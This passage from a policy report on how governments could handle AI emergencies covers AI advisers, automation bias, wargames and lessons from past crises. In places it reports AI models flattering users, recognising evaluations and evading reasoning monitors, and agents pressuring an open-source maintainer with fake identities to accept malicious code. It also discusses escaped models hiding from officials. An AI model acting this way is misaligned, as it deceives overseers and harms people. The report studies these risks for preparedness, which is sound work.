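An AI adviser may tell leaders what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Ministers have always had human flatterers, but an AI adviser is easier to test for flattery. Staff can ask it the same question in two separate conversations, saying in one that the minister favours a shutdown and in the other that the minister opposes it, and check whether the advice changes to match.

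The adviser may also share flaws with the system causing the emergency, perhaps because it is a copy or a closely related model. METR faced this problem when it used a model that had joined the Hugging Face attack to analyse that attack. A closely related model could still help predict what the escaped model will do, since it might behave similarly. But it would be a poor choice for judging whether the escaped model is dangerous, because training may have taught both models to conceal the same things.

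Finally, the adviser's developer may have a stake in the decision. BP's engineers advised the government on BP's well, but officials at least knew the advice came from BP. If a minister asks a chatbot whether to shut down its developer's most valuable model, the developer has trained that chatbot and written its standing instructions, and can still change both. Even if the developer never interfered, officials would have no way to show that it hadn't. A government can avoid the problem by using a model from another company, or one whose weights it holds on its own computers.

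### Why a second model adds little

Asking several AI models and following the majority can reduce mistakes if the models' errors are independent. Suppose three AI advisers each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and about one in 730 unanimous answers is wrong.

Now suppose that half of each adviser's errors come from questions that mislead all three. The majority is then wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 17. Adding more advisers of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 5 per cent, because all of them are wrong on those questions. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive such a floor mathematically. They also analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models, and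 their predictions of how well committees of models would perform were much more accurate when they allowed for shared errors.

Other tests suggest that models share a lot of their errors:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4 per cent of them, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.
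- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.65 on average, after adjusting for extreme values.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

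By a standard formula, N advisers whose errors have correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.65, fifteen advisers are worth about one and a half independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses this formula for votes.

Buying AI advisers from different companies does not reliably prevent them from making the same mistakes. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. This probably overstates how often models share mistakes in general, because the researchers chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

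In the same test, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A person who makes different mistakes can therefore give a more useful second opinion than another model that is more accurate on average. The Soviet Union wanted a satellite at a different angle for the same reason. But the person has to reach a view before reading the model's answer, or their opinion won't be independent either.

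### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with a simple military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some of these features hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

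In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But how often people change their answers is a loose measure of overconfidence, because changing an answer after good advice is sensible.

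Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes more directly in 2025. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI advice was wrong and participants could see enough to know it, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the others about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for other differences between the groups. The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.

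Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and take this as evidence of too much distrust. That figure is probably too high, because they counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. Judging by the number of trials, this seems to have included people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested, whereas the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Training may therefore help people trust a machine to the right degree. But identifying aircraft is very different from deciding whether to cut off a data centre. The cadets could compare a one-word answer with a picture, while a minister might receive several pages of well-written advice and have nothing to check it against.

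A more reliable adviser can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If an AI adviser had been right all week, officials would probably check its advice less closely and could miss a mistake.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied AI advisers, usually by having language models play a country's leader. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict.

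Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the same idea with newer models and longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

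At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. It happened twice with GPT-5.2, both times because the program had made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme, and only Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately.

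The most useful result for emergency planning is that GPT-5.2 escalated further when games had a deadline. It played cautiously without one and lost all four of those games, but won six of the eight games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 to 900. If the same is true of advice, a model that recommends patience in a rehearsal without a deadline could recommend force in an emergency that has one.

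This evidence is weaker than the size of the change suggests, because samples of four and eight games are very small. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, so the model may have been reacting to something else in that scenario. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

Simulated play shows even less about how often a real AI adviser would recommend escalation. The models were playing leaders who were trying to win, and they were sometimes told that their opportunity might not come again. An adviser to a real government would have different instructions and would talk to people with views of their own. Payne's games also had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security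 experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

Before relying on a model, a government can run its own tests for that sensitivity. Staff could give the model the same emergency with and without a deadline, or with the two countries' roles reversed, and see whether its recommendation changes. They could do this thousands of times at little cost, which nobody could do with a human adviser.

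### The case for AI advisers

An AI adviser would be most valuable where officials lack time or expertise, as they did during the BP oil spill. A current model could read all the engineering reports from such an event within minutes and can already answer many questions on most technical subjects. In a takeoff emergency, people without such help might not keep up at all.

AI systems have also become very good at forecasting. In December 2026, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots statistically tied in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The spring 2026 contest was similarly close, but a year before it the professionals had led by 20 points. In the spring 2026 contest, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals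 answered 99 of them.

Other results are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Cup in September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of prediction.

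Some of this skill may not carry over to an emergency. *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for some questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters has demonstrably beaten it. No market would give the odds that an escaped model has a second hiding place. Most tournament questions are also familiar, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, while officials in an emergency would want to know what would happen if they did something nobody had tried. Human experts would face the same difficulty, though, and an AI forecaster that does as well as the best people on ordinary questions is still worth consulting.

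Consistency is a more serious worry. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four variants of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for those five models was 85.8 per cent. A government that tried a model only once on each kind of question could therefore easily overestimate how reliable the model is.

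The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People got about 91 per cent of the original questions right on a single try, but nobody tested whether they would do so 16 times. Visual mistakes also made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, but most of the advice a minister reads is text. On questions without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent for consistency.

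In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This kind of mistake is rarer but matters more for advice in a crisis. Officials make the same mistake when they treat a new crisis as a repeat of an old one. An AI adviser may know far more history than they do and still miss a crucial difference between this emergency and earlier ones.

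Governments could test for such weaknesses in advance, but the tests would help only if models behaved the same way in a real emergency. OpenAI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the best consistency score in *Humanity's First Exam*, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises tests might give careful advice in all of them and different advice in a real emergency. It might also mistake a real takeoff emergency for a test, since the emergency would look a lot like the scenarios researchers invent. The reverse happened in 1979, when NORAD's computers presented a test as a real attack.

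### What governments already use

The best-documented use of AI advice in a recent crisis is military. In the 2026 war against Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Senior commanders received information in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Maven helps commanders choose targets, a much narrower decision than whether to fight.

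Political leaders have used chatbots more casually. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he quite often asked AI tools for a second opinion. Earlier that year New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither was managing an emergency, but leaders who routinely consult chatbots will probably also do so during one.

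Kyle's questions became public because a journalist made a freedom-of-information request. In an emergency, colleagues would need to see such records immediately, both the questions and the answers. If a minister arrives at a meeting convinced that a data centre's power must be cut tonight, someone should be able to check whether the minister asked the model what to do or asked it for reasons to cut the power.

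## Can exercises make up for missing history?

Before an AI emergency, exercises can show officials which powers, contacts and plans they lack, but they cannot show how a real model would behave or how likely any outcome is. They help only if someone then fixes the problems. In 2016 a rehearsal showed that Britain was not ready for a severe pandemic, and the government had not acted on most of its lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

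### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers and talk through an emergency that a facilitator describes in stages. RAND's "Day After" exercises on artificial general intelligence are among the best documented. Each takes two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 players, who often act as the US president's most senior security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. The expert then describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record what the players disagree about and what they wish they had. The centre that runs these exercises has held hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

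Exercises are good at exposing jobs that everyone assumed someone else was doing. In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour exercise on an AI incident with companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. It helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact at each other's organizations, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). But this knowledge goes out of date as people leave. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, probably including some of those contacts.

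Exercises cannot show how often something would happen in a real emergency. Suppose players choose a shutdown in all four runs of a scenario. Even if the runs were a random sample of real crises, a true shutdown rate of only 47 per cent would produce that result about one time in 20. The runs are also far from a random sample, because the same designers wrote them all and chose the players. More runs would show more clearly how people react to that scenario, but not how a real emergency would go.

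Some exercises can measure cause and effect. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental wargames to study how people make decisions with AI under pressure. If organisers gave an AI adviser to a random half of the groups, any consistent difference between the halves would probably be due to the adviser. This requires many groups playing the same scenario, whereas most AI exercises so far have been discussions.

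### The robot insurgency

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, players learn that unknown attackers have hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world, have begun to take over factories, and do not communicate.

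Smith and colleagues report that the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the correct response a week later. Players also favoured more aggressive measures because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow.

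They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. But they did not know which systems to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the networks it would need to organise a response.

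The players also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. It is much better to discover this disagreement in an exercise than while addressing the public in a real emergency.

The findings are weaker evidence about officials than the setting suggests. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The other three runs had 39 players, six of them officials and the rest analysts. The scenario also provided the correct culprit after a week, so it could not test whether ministers would believe such a finding or what they would do if the experts disagreed.

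RAND ran exercises in three European countries, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Shamir and colleagues found that players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. The state had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company also meant admitting the state's own mistake. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the officials lost the leverage they had over a single developer.

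### Playing out an AI race

Other exercises, such as Intelligence Rising, cover years of AI development. Teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build ever more powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. In these games, races between the teams tended to make the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

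These patterns come from the facilitators' experience, and the people who designed the game also ran it and wrote the paper. They deliberately made AI progress fast, which leaves players less time to build trust. They also did not foresee how important start-ups would become. The games are therefore a good source of questions, such as what would make an agreement last, but weak evidence that real governments would behave the same way.

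*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group, describes AI companies automating their own research and building AI far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The group held about 25 tabletop exercises while writing the scenario and still runs them. One player acts as the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes safe and dangerous ones.

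A player who took part in two of these games described opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI than the real one and proposed a long pause. China made a counterproposal, but even partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. China accepted a pause because it would probably have lost the race otherwise, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried one, but it had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not want to stop. The AI systems won easily. Two games cannot establish that a pause requires American leadership, and another player thought that China could have been bolder. Diplomats could still use these games to examine what a country that is behind could offer one that is ahead.

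### Rehearsals in 2026

On 27 April 2026 the US Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to a half-day exercise at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, set during a Pacific crisis in 2027, an enemy was using AI to attack the Army's networks, and the attacks arguably adapted too fast for human defenders to keep up. Each executive suggested a response, and officers and officials asked questions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, concluded that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept in letting AI agents act on their own.

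Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) reported that Eubank listed 19 lessons, none of which was a product. The Army still planned to buy some of the AI tools that came up in the exercise. Buying them may be sensible, but many of the companies that took part sell such tools, and a group of civil liberties lawyers or retired network engineers might have suggested something else.

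*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives rehearsed responses to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. A state used the AI in both American exercises, and criminals used it in the European ones, so none of these officials had to deal with a model that nobody controlled.

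AI companies have been rehearsing mainly for the political aftermath of a disaster. Curi reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for a public and political revolt. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They expected Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and then try to shut down AI quickly. They focused on educating members of Congress. They saw no chance of regulation passing yet, but wanted to influence the laws Congress would turn to after a catastrophe.

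Curi wrote that many top researchers and executives consider a major incident inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable".

Companies have good reason to prepare for the politics, because legislators can act fast after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and much of it came from proposals that officials already had. But this preparation mostly protects the companies' interests. A government would benefit more if companies practised telling an official in the middle of the night that a model was missing. They may well run such drills too, and not discuss them with reporters.

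### Does rehearsal improve the response?

In 1987 the emergency services around Sioux City, Iowa, rehearsed the crash of a large airliner. Two years later a DC-10 that had lost its hydraulic controls crashed at the city's airport, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Rescuers partly credited the rehearsal. They were also lucky that the hospitals were changing shifts and had extra staff, and that many members of the National Guard were on duty at the airport.

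In Manchester, an exercise exposed a problem that recurred in a real attack. The city's emergency services rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack in May 2016, and the police were slow to pass vital information to the other services. A year later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The police officer coordinating the first response was overwhelmed, communication broke down again, and the fire service took more than two hours to reach the scene.

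Nobody can rerun an emergency without the rehearsal to see what difference it made, so most research on health emergency exercises measures what participants learned or how confident they felt. Confidence is poor evidence that an exercise worked, since an official can leave one confident in a bad plan. Sioux City and Manchester also rehearsed familiar kinds of emergency, in which responders mostly needed to do known jobs quickly and together.

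The usual example of exercises helping with unfamiliar events is the oil company Shell, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners took managers through scenarios in which oil became scarce and expensive. When Arab producers cut supplies in 1973, Shell is said to have adapted faster than its rivals. But much of this account comes from Shell's own planners, and the company had months to adapt.

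Britain's Exercise Cygnus was a rehearsal that found problems officials then left in place. For three days in October 2016, about 950 people played out a severe influenza pandemic. The final report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Whitehall kept the lessons secret from local government. By June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully acted on only eight of the 22 lessons. It had moved some of the staff responsible to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

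The United States had a similar experience. In 2019 an exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated a respiratory virus that spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies were confused about which of them was in charge. COVID-19 appeared within months, before anyone had done much to resolve that confusion.

Officials would probably have made better use of Exercise Cygnus if its findings had been public. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and for governments to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise unless national security prevents it. The same publication rule would suit AI exercises, because a legislature could then ask a year later whether anyone had written the plans that an exercise found missing.

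### What the designers assume

Cygnus also shows how a scenario can lead players to overlook the most important question. It began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely. Players discussed how to cope with the sick and the dead, and had little reason to ask whether the country could have stopped the virus. Earlier that year a smaller exercise, Alice, had simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus. Participants discussed contact tracing and quarantine, both of which Britain badly needed in 2020.

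The AI exercises contain assumptions of the same kind. Many players in the robot insurgency thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the scenario had already put the agents in systems all over the world. A scenario with one copy on one company's computers might have left them far more hopeful. In the exercises based on *AI 2027*, powerful AI systems can be extremely persuasive, but the player who described the two games doubted that real ones would be. One purpose of the game Intelligence Rising is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a description by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began. That is a legitimate teaching aim, but players who leave more worried have not learned anything new about how likely the danger is.

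Designers can reduce this problem by changing one assumption at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning their scenario with players who can quickly trace the attack, to see how much that ability helps. A sceptic could also write a version, perhaps one where the suspected attack turns out to be a series of botched software repairs, as the November outages apparently were. If players respond the same way when there is no rogue AI, the exercise has revealed a dangerous habit.

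### What near misses add

Thomas Schelling, who designed games for American officials, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. One of the best reasons to hold an exercise is that players surprise one another, but an AI model in an exercise does only what some person thinks of.

Real models have already done things that few exercise designers would have put in a scenario. In late July 2026, during routine tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, 2026). A scenario writer would more likely have had the models break into the project than pressure its maintainer. The institute changed its testing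 procedures afterwards (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026).

Near misses also show how people behave when they are not being tested. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, according to a CNN report described by Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. Biddle thinks this could have led to human extinction, though that would have taken several further serious mistakes. The episode is better evidence about automation bias than a game whose players expect the facilitator to trick them.

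An organisation can fail to learn from a near miss as easily as from an exercise. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed their mistake in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that other crews might do the same, but the company did not send out new instructions. Eighteen months later, operators made the same mistake at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company.

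Aviation built a better system after a similar failure. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. In 1976 NASA started a confidential reporting service for the whole industry, which gives pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties. AI developers could use a similar service, since a flaw in one company's test environment may well exist in another's.

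Surviving a near miss can also make people complacent. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets after several earlier flights. Those flights landed safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. An AI company whose agents have escaped three times without hurting anyone could reason the same way. It would learn more by asking what would have happened if the agents had escaped to do something more harmful than get test answers.

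Organisers of an exercise could give officials the alerts that OpenAI had on 4 July 2026, in the order they arrived, and see when someone thinks to look for a message board. In a second run, they could make the agents try to stay hidden. The first run would rest on real records, so players could compare their decisions with what happened and know exactly where the designers' guesses began.

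## Which lessons from past crises still hold?

Lessons about how a government organises itself mostly still apply in an AI emergency, because ministers and agencies would work much as they do now. Lessons about handling an opponent still apply when the opponent is a company or a state, but hardly at all when it is an AI system. Reversible steps and openness with the public usually still make sense, though an escaped model could exploit both.

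### Eight lessons and what they rely on

Each lesson in the table depends on some feature of the situation that one or more of the five claimed differences may remove.

| Lesson | A case behind it | What it relies on | What threatens it most | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in advance who decides | Financial crisis of 2007–08 | The rules cover the event that happens | No precedent | Yes, if the rules do not assume one scenario |
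| Use existing institutions | Financial crisis of 2007–08 | An institution has suitable powers and skills | No precedent | Yes for bank failures and cyberattacks, partly for an escaped model |
| Get independent technical advice | Deepwater Horizon | Outsiders have data and time to learn | Private knowledge, speed, AI advisers | Only if the experts are there beforehand |
| Keep channels to the opponent open | Cuban Missile Crisis | The opponent can answer, keep promises and lose something | AI adversary | Yes for states and companies, hardly for a model |
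| Prefer reversible steps | Cuban Missile Crisis | The danger stays put while officials learn more | Speed, AI adversary | Often |
| Tell the public what officials know | Three Mile Island | Officials know something true, and saying it does not help the opponent | Private knowledge, AI adversary | Mostly |
| Install automatic halts | Flash Crash | Something measurable changes before the damage | No precedent | Yes, for things a developer can count |
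| Coordinate with other countries | Financial crisis of 2007–08 | Countries share the harm and agree on its cause | Rivalry between states, which is not one of the five | Depends on who is harmed |

Independent advice faces the most threats, but employing specialists before an emergency helps with all of them. A government that has done so depends less on the developer, loses less time and has people who can question an AI adviser.

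### Choosing steps that officials can undo

Kennedy preferred a naval quarantine of Cuba to an air strike partly because he could still order the air strike later. A reversible step gives officials time to learn more, and it does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

Choosing reversible steps works less well if the danger can react or spread in the meantime. A cloud company can easily restore an account it has suspended, but the copies of a model that were using it may infer that someone has found them, and officials cannot undo that. Doing nothing can have equally permanent effects. In March 2020 Britain could have imposed restrictions and lifted them two weeks later, but it could not reverse the infections that spread during two weeks of waiting.

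The case for waiting depends heavily on the danger staying where it is, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is loose in a data centre. They could destroy the hardware now, which would cost £5 billion and be certain to work. Or they could cut the building off from the internet for a day, at a cost of £100 million, and destroy the hardware only if they find the model. If the model is there and gets out during that day, it does £50 billion of damage.

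Let q be the chance that the model escapes if it is there. Waiting a day has an expected cost of £0.1 billion for the delay, £1 billion for the one-in-five chance of having to destroy the hardware anyway, and £10 billion times q for a possible escape. This total is below £5 billion if q is below 39 per cent. If officials were 60 per cent sure that the model was there, waiting would be better only if q were below about 6 per cent.

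Officials should therefore look for reversible steps that also contain the danger. Disconnecting a whole building does this if nothing has left it yet, but closing accounts one by one does not. Officials should be most careful with reversible steps when they are already fairly sure the danger is real, although that is when a cautious official might most want to take one.

### What to tell the public

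Being open with the public is easiest when officials have accurate information that people can act on. During the BP oil spill, officials repeated an estimate of the leak that was far too low, and they lost trust when better estimates appeared. At Three Mile Island, the public heard on a Saturday night that the reactor might explode, and by Sunday afternoon experts agreed that it could not.

Waiting a day would have avoided the reactor scare, but the government did not settle on a figure for the oil leak until August, more than three months after the explosion. Officials who cannot wait that long can say how sure they are. In November, the homeland security secretary told reporters he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not a coordinated attack and said what he thought had caused them, so people could see how much doubt remained.

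An escaped model might also monitor public announcements. If a minister said that investigators were identifying copies of the model by their network traffic, the copies could change their traffic. The need for secrecy is only partly new, since Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for most of a week. But secrecy would do more harm against a model that spreads, because thousands of network operators could help find the copies if they knew what to look for.

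Officials could immediately tell the public what to do and say how sure they are, while giving detection methods to operators through a closed channel, which they would have to set up beforehand. They would also need a way to prove that a message came from them, since an AI system that can imitate a minister's voice can issue false instructions.

### Three crises and the rules that followed

The advice to rely on existing institutions comes largely from the financial crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), examines how a crisis could lead to international rules for AI. They think binding rules are close to impossible today because the United States and China each put national advantage first, and many other countries want access to the technology more than limits on it. A crisis could change this for a while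 by making inaction look worse than agreement.

They chose three crises that differed in their global impact, in how much countries' outcomes depended on one another, and in how governments responded. They call the response to the financial crisis interventionist, the response to the WannaCry cyberattack networked, and the response to COVID-19 improvised. They drew on published work and interviews with experts.

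The financial crisis began in the American market for risky mortgages and spread through banks and investors that owed one another money. Assets lost more than $2 trillion in value. Central banks lent heavily to keep banks running, and governments guaranteed them or bailed them out. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and its members turned an existing body into the stronger Financial Stability Board. The Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules on bank capital followed. Regulators now score the world's largest banks, and any bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision.

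The wording of emergency powers mattered a great deal in 2008. American officials said they had no legal way to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG under a Depression-era law for "unusual and exigent circumstances". The law's drafters had not foreseen AIG's problem, complex bets on other companies' debts, but they had written the power broadly enough to cover it. Some economists think the same law could have covered Lehman.

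A law for AI emergencies could be similarly broad about the cause and strict about who may use it and for how long. Chatham House recommends contingency powers that take effect under defined conditions, with limits set by judges and a duty of transparency. But the more exactly a law defines those conditions, the more likely it is to miss an emergency that nobody has imagined.

WannaCry was a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Private security companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the response at first. On the first evening, an independent researcher stopped the spread by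 registering a web address that the program checked before running.

Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks after WannaCry, but that the attack led to few international rules because no institution had the authority to make them. WannaCry was also unusually easy to stop, because Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier and the malware checked a web address to determine whether to shut down. An escaped AI model is unlikely to have a similar off switch.

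COVID-19 is the paper's example of failure. The official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of excess deaths are several times higher. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments cooperate. Countries chose very different policies, competed for vaccines and blamed one another for the outbreak.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that four factors affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

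- Framing affects whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat, and so which measures they will accept.
- Legitimate authority lets a few people decide quickly. If others contest it, the response stalls.
- Institutional pathways, such as existing laws, forums and emergency procedures, turn decisions into action. Crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
- Aligned incentives keep a reform in place after attention has moved on.

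In their account, the financial response worked because four conditions held together. All the major economies suffered at the same time, people understood how the losses were spreading, suitable institutions existed, and emergency powers let those institutions act fast.

Wilkinson and colleagues mostly judge the crises by the rules that followed, so their work is better evidence about the years after an emergency than about its first days. In the financial crisis, for example, the G20 leaders met two months after Lehman failed, and regulators agreed on Basel III in 2010. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the success of the financial response is disputed.

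They may also overstate how well officials understood the crisis at the time. The US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, but within weeks of getting the money, it was putting funds directly into banks instead. Still, officials in different countries could discuss capital and lending in the same terms, which made it easier to correct such mistakes together.

Three cases are too few to show which of the four conditions mattered most. COVID-19 hurt every major economy too, and the WHO had existed since 1948, so shared harm and an existing institution are not enough if the institution is weak and governments disagree about what happened.

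### Would an AI emergency resemble 2008?

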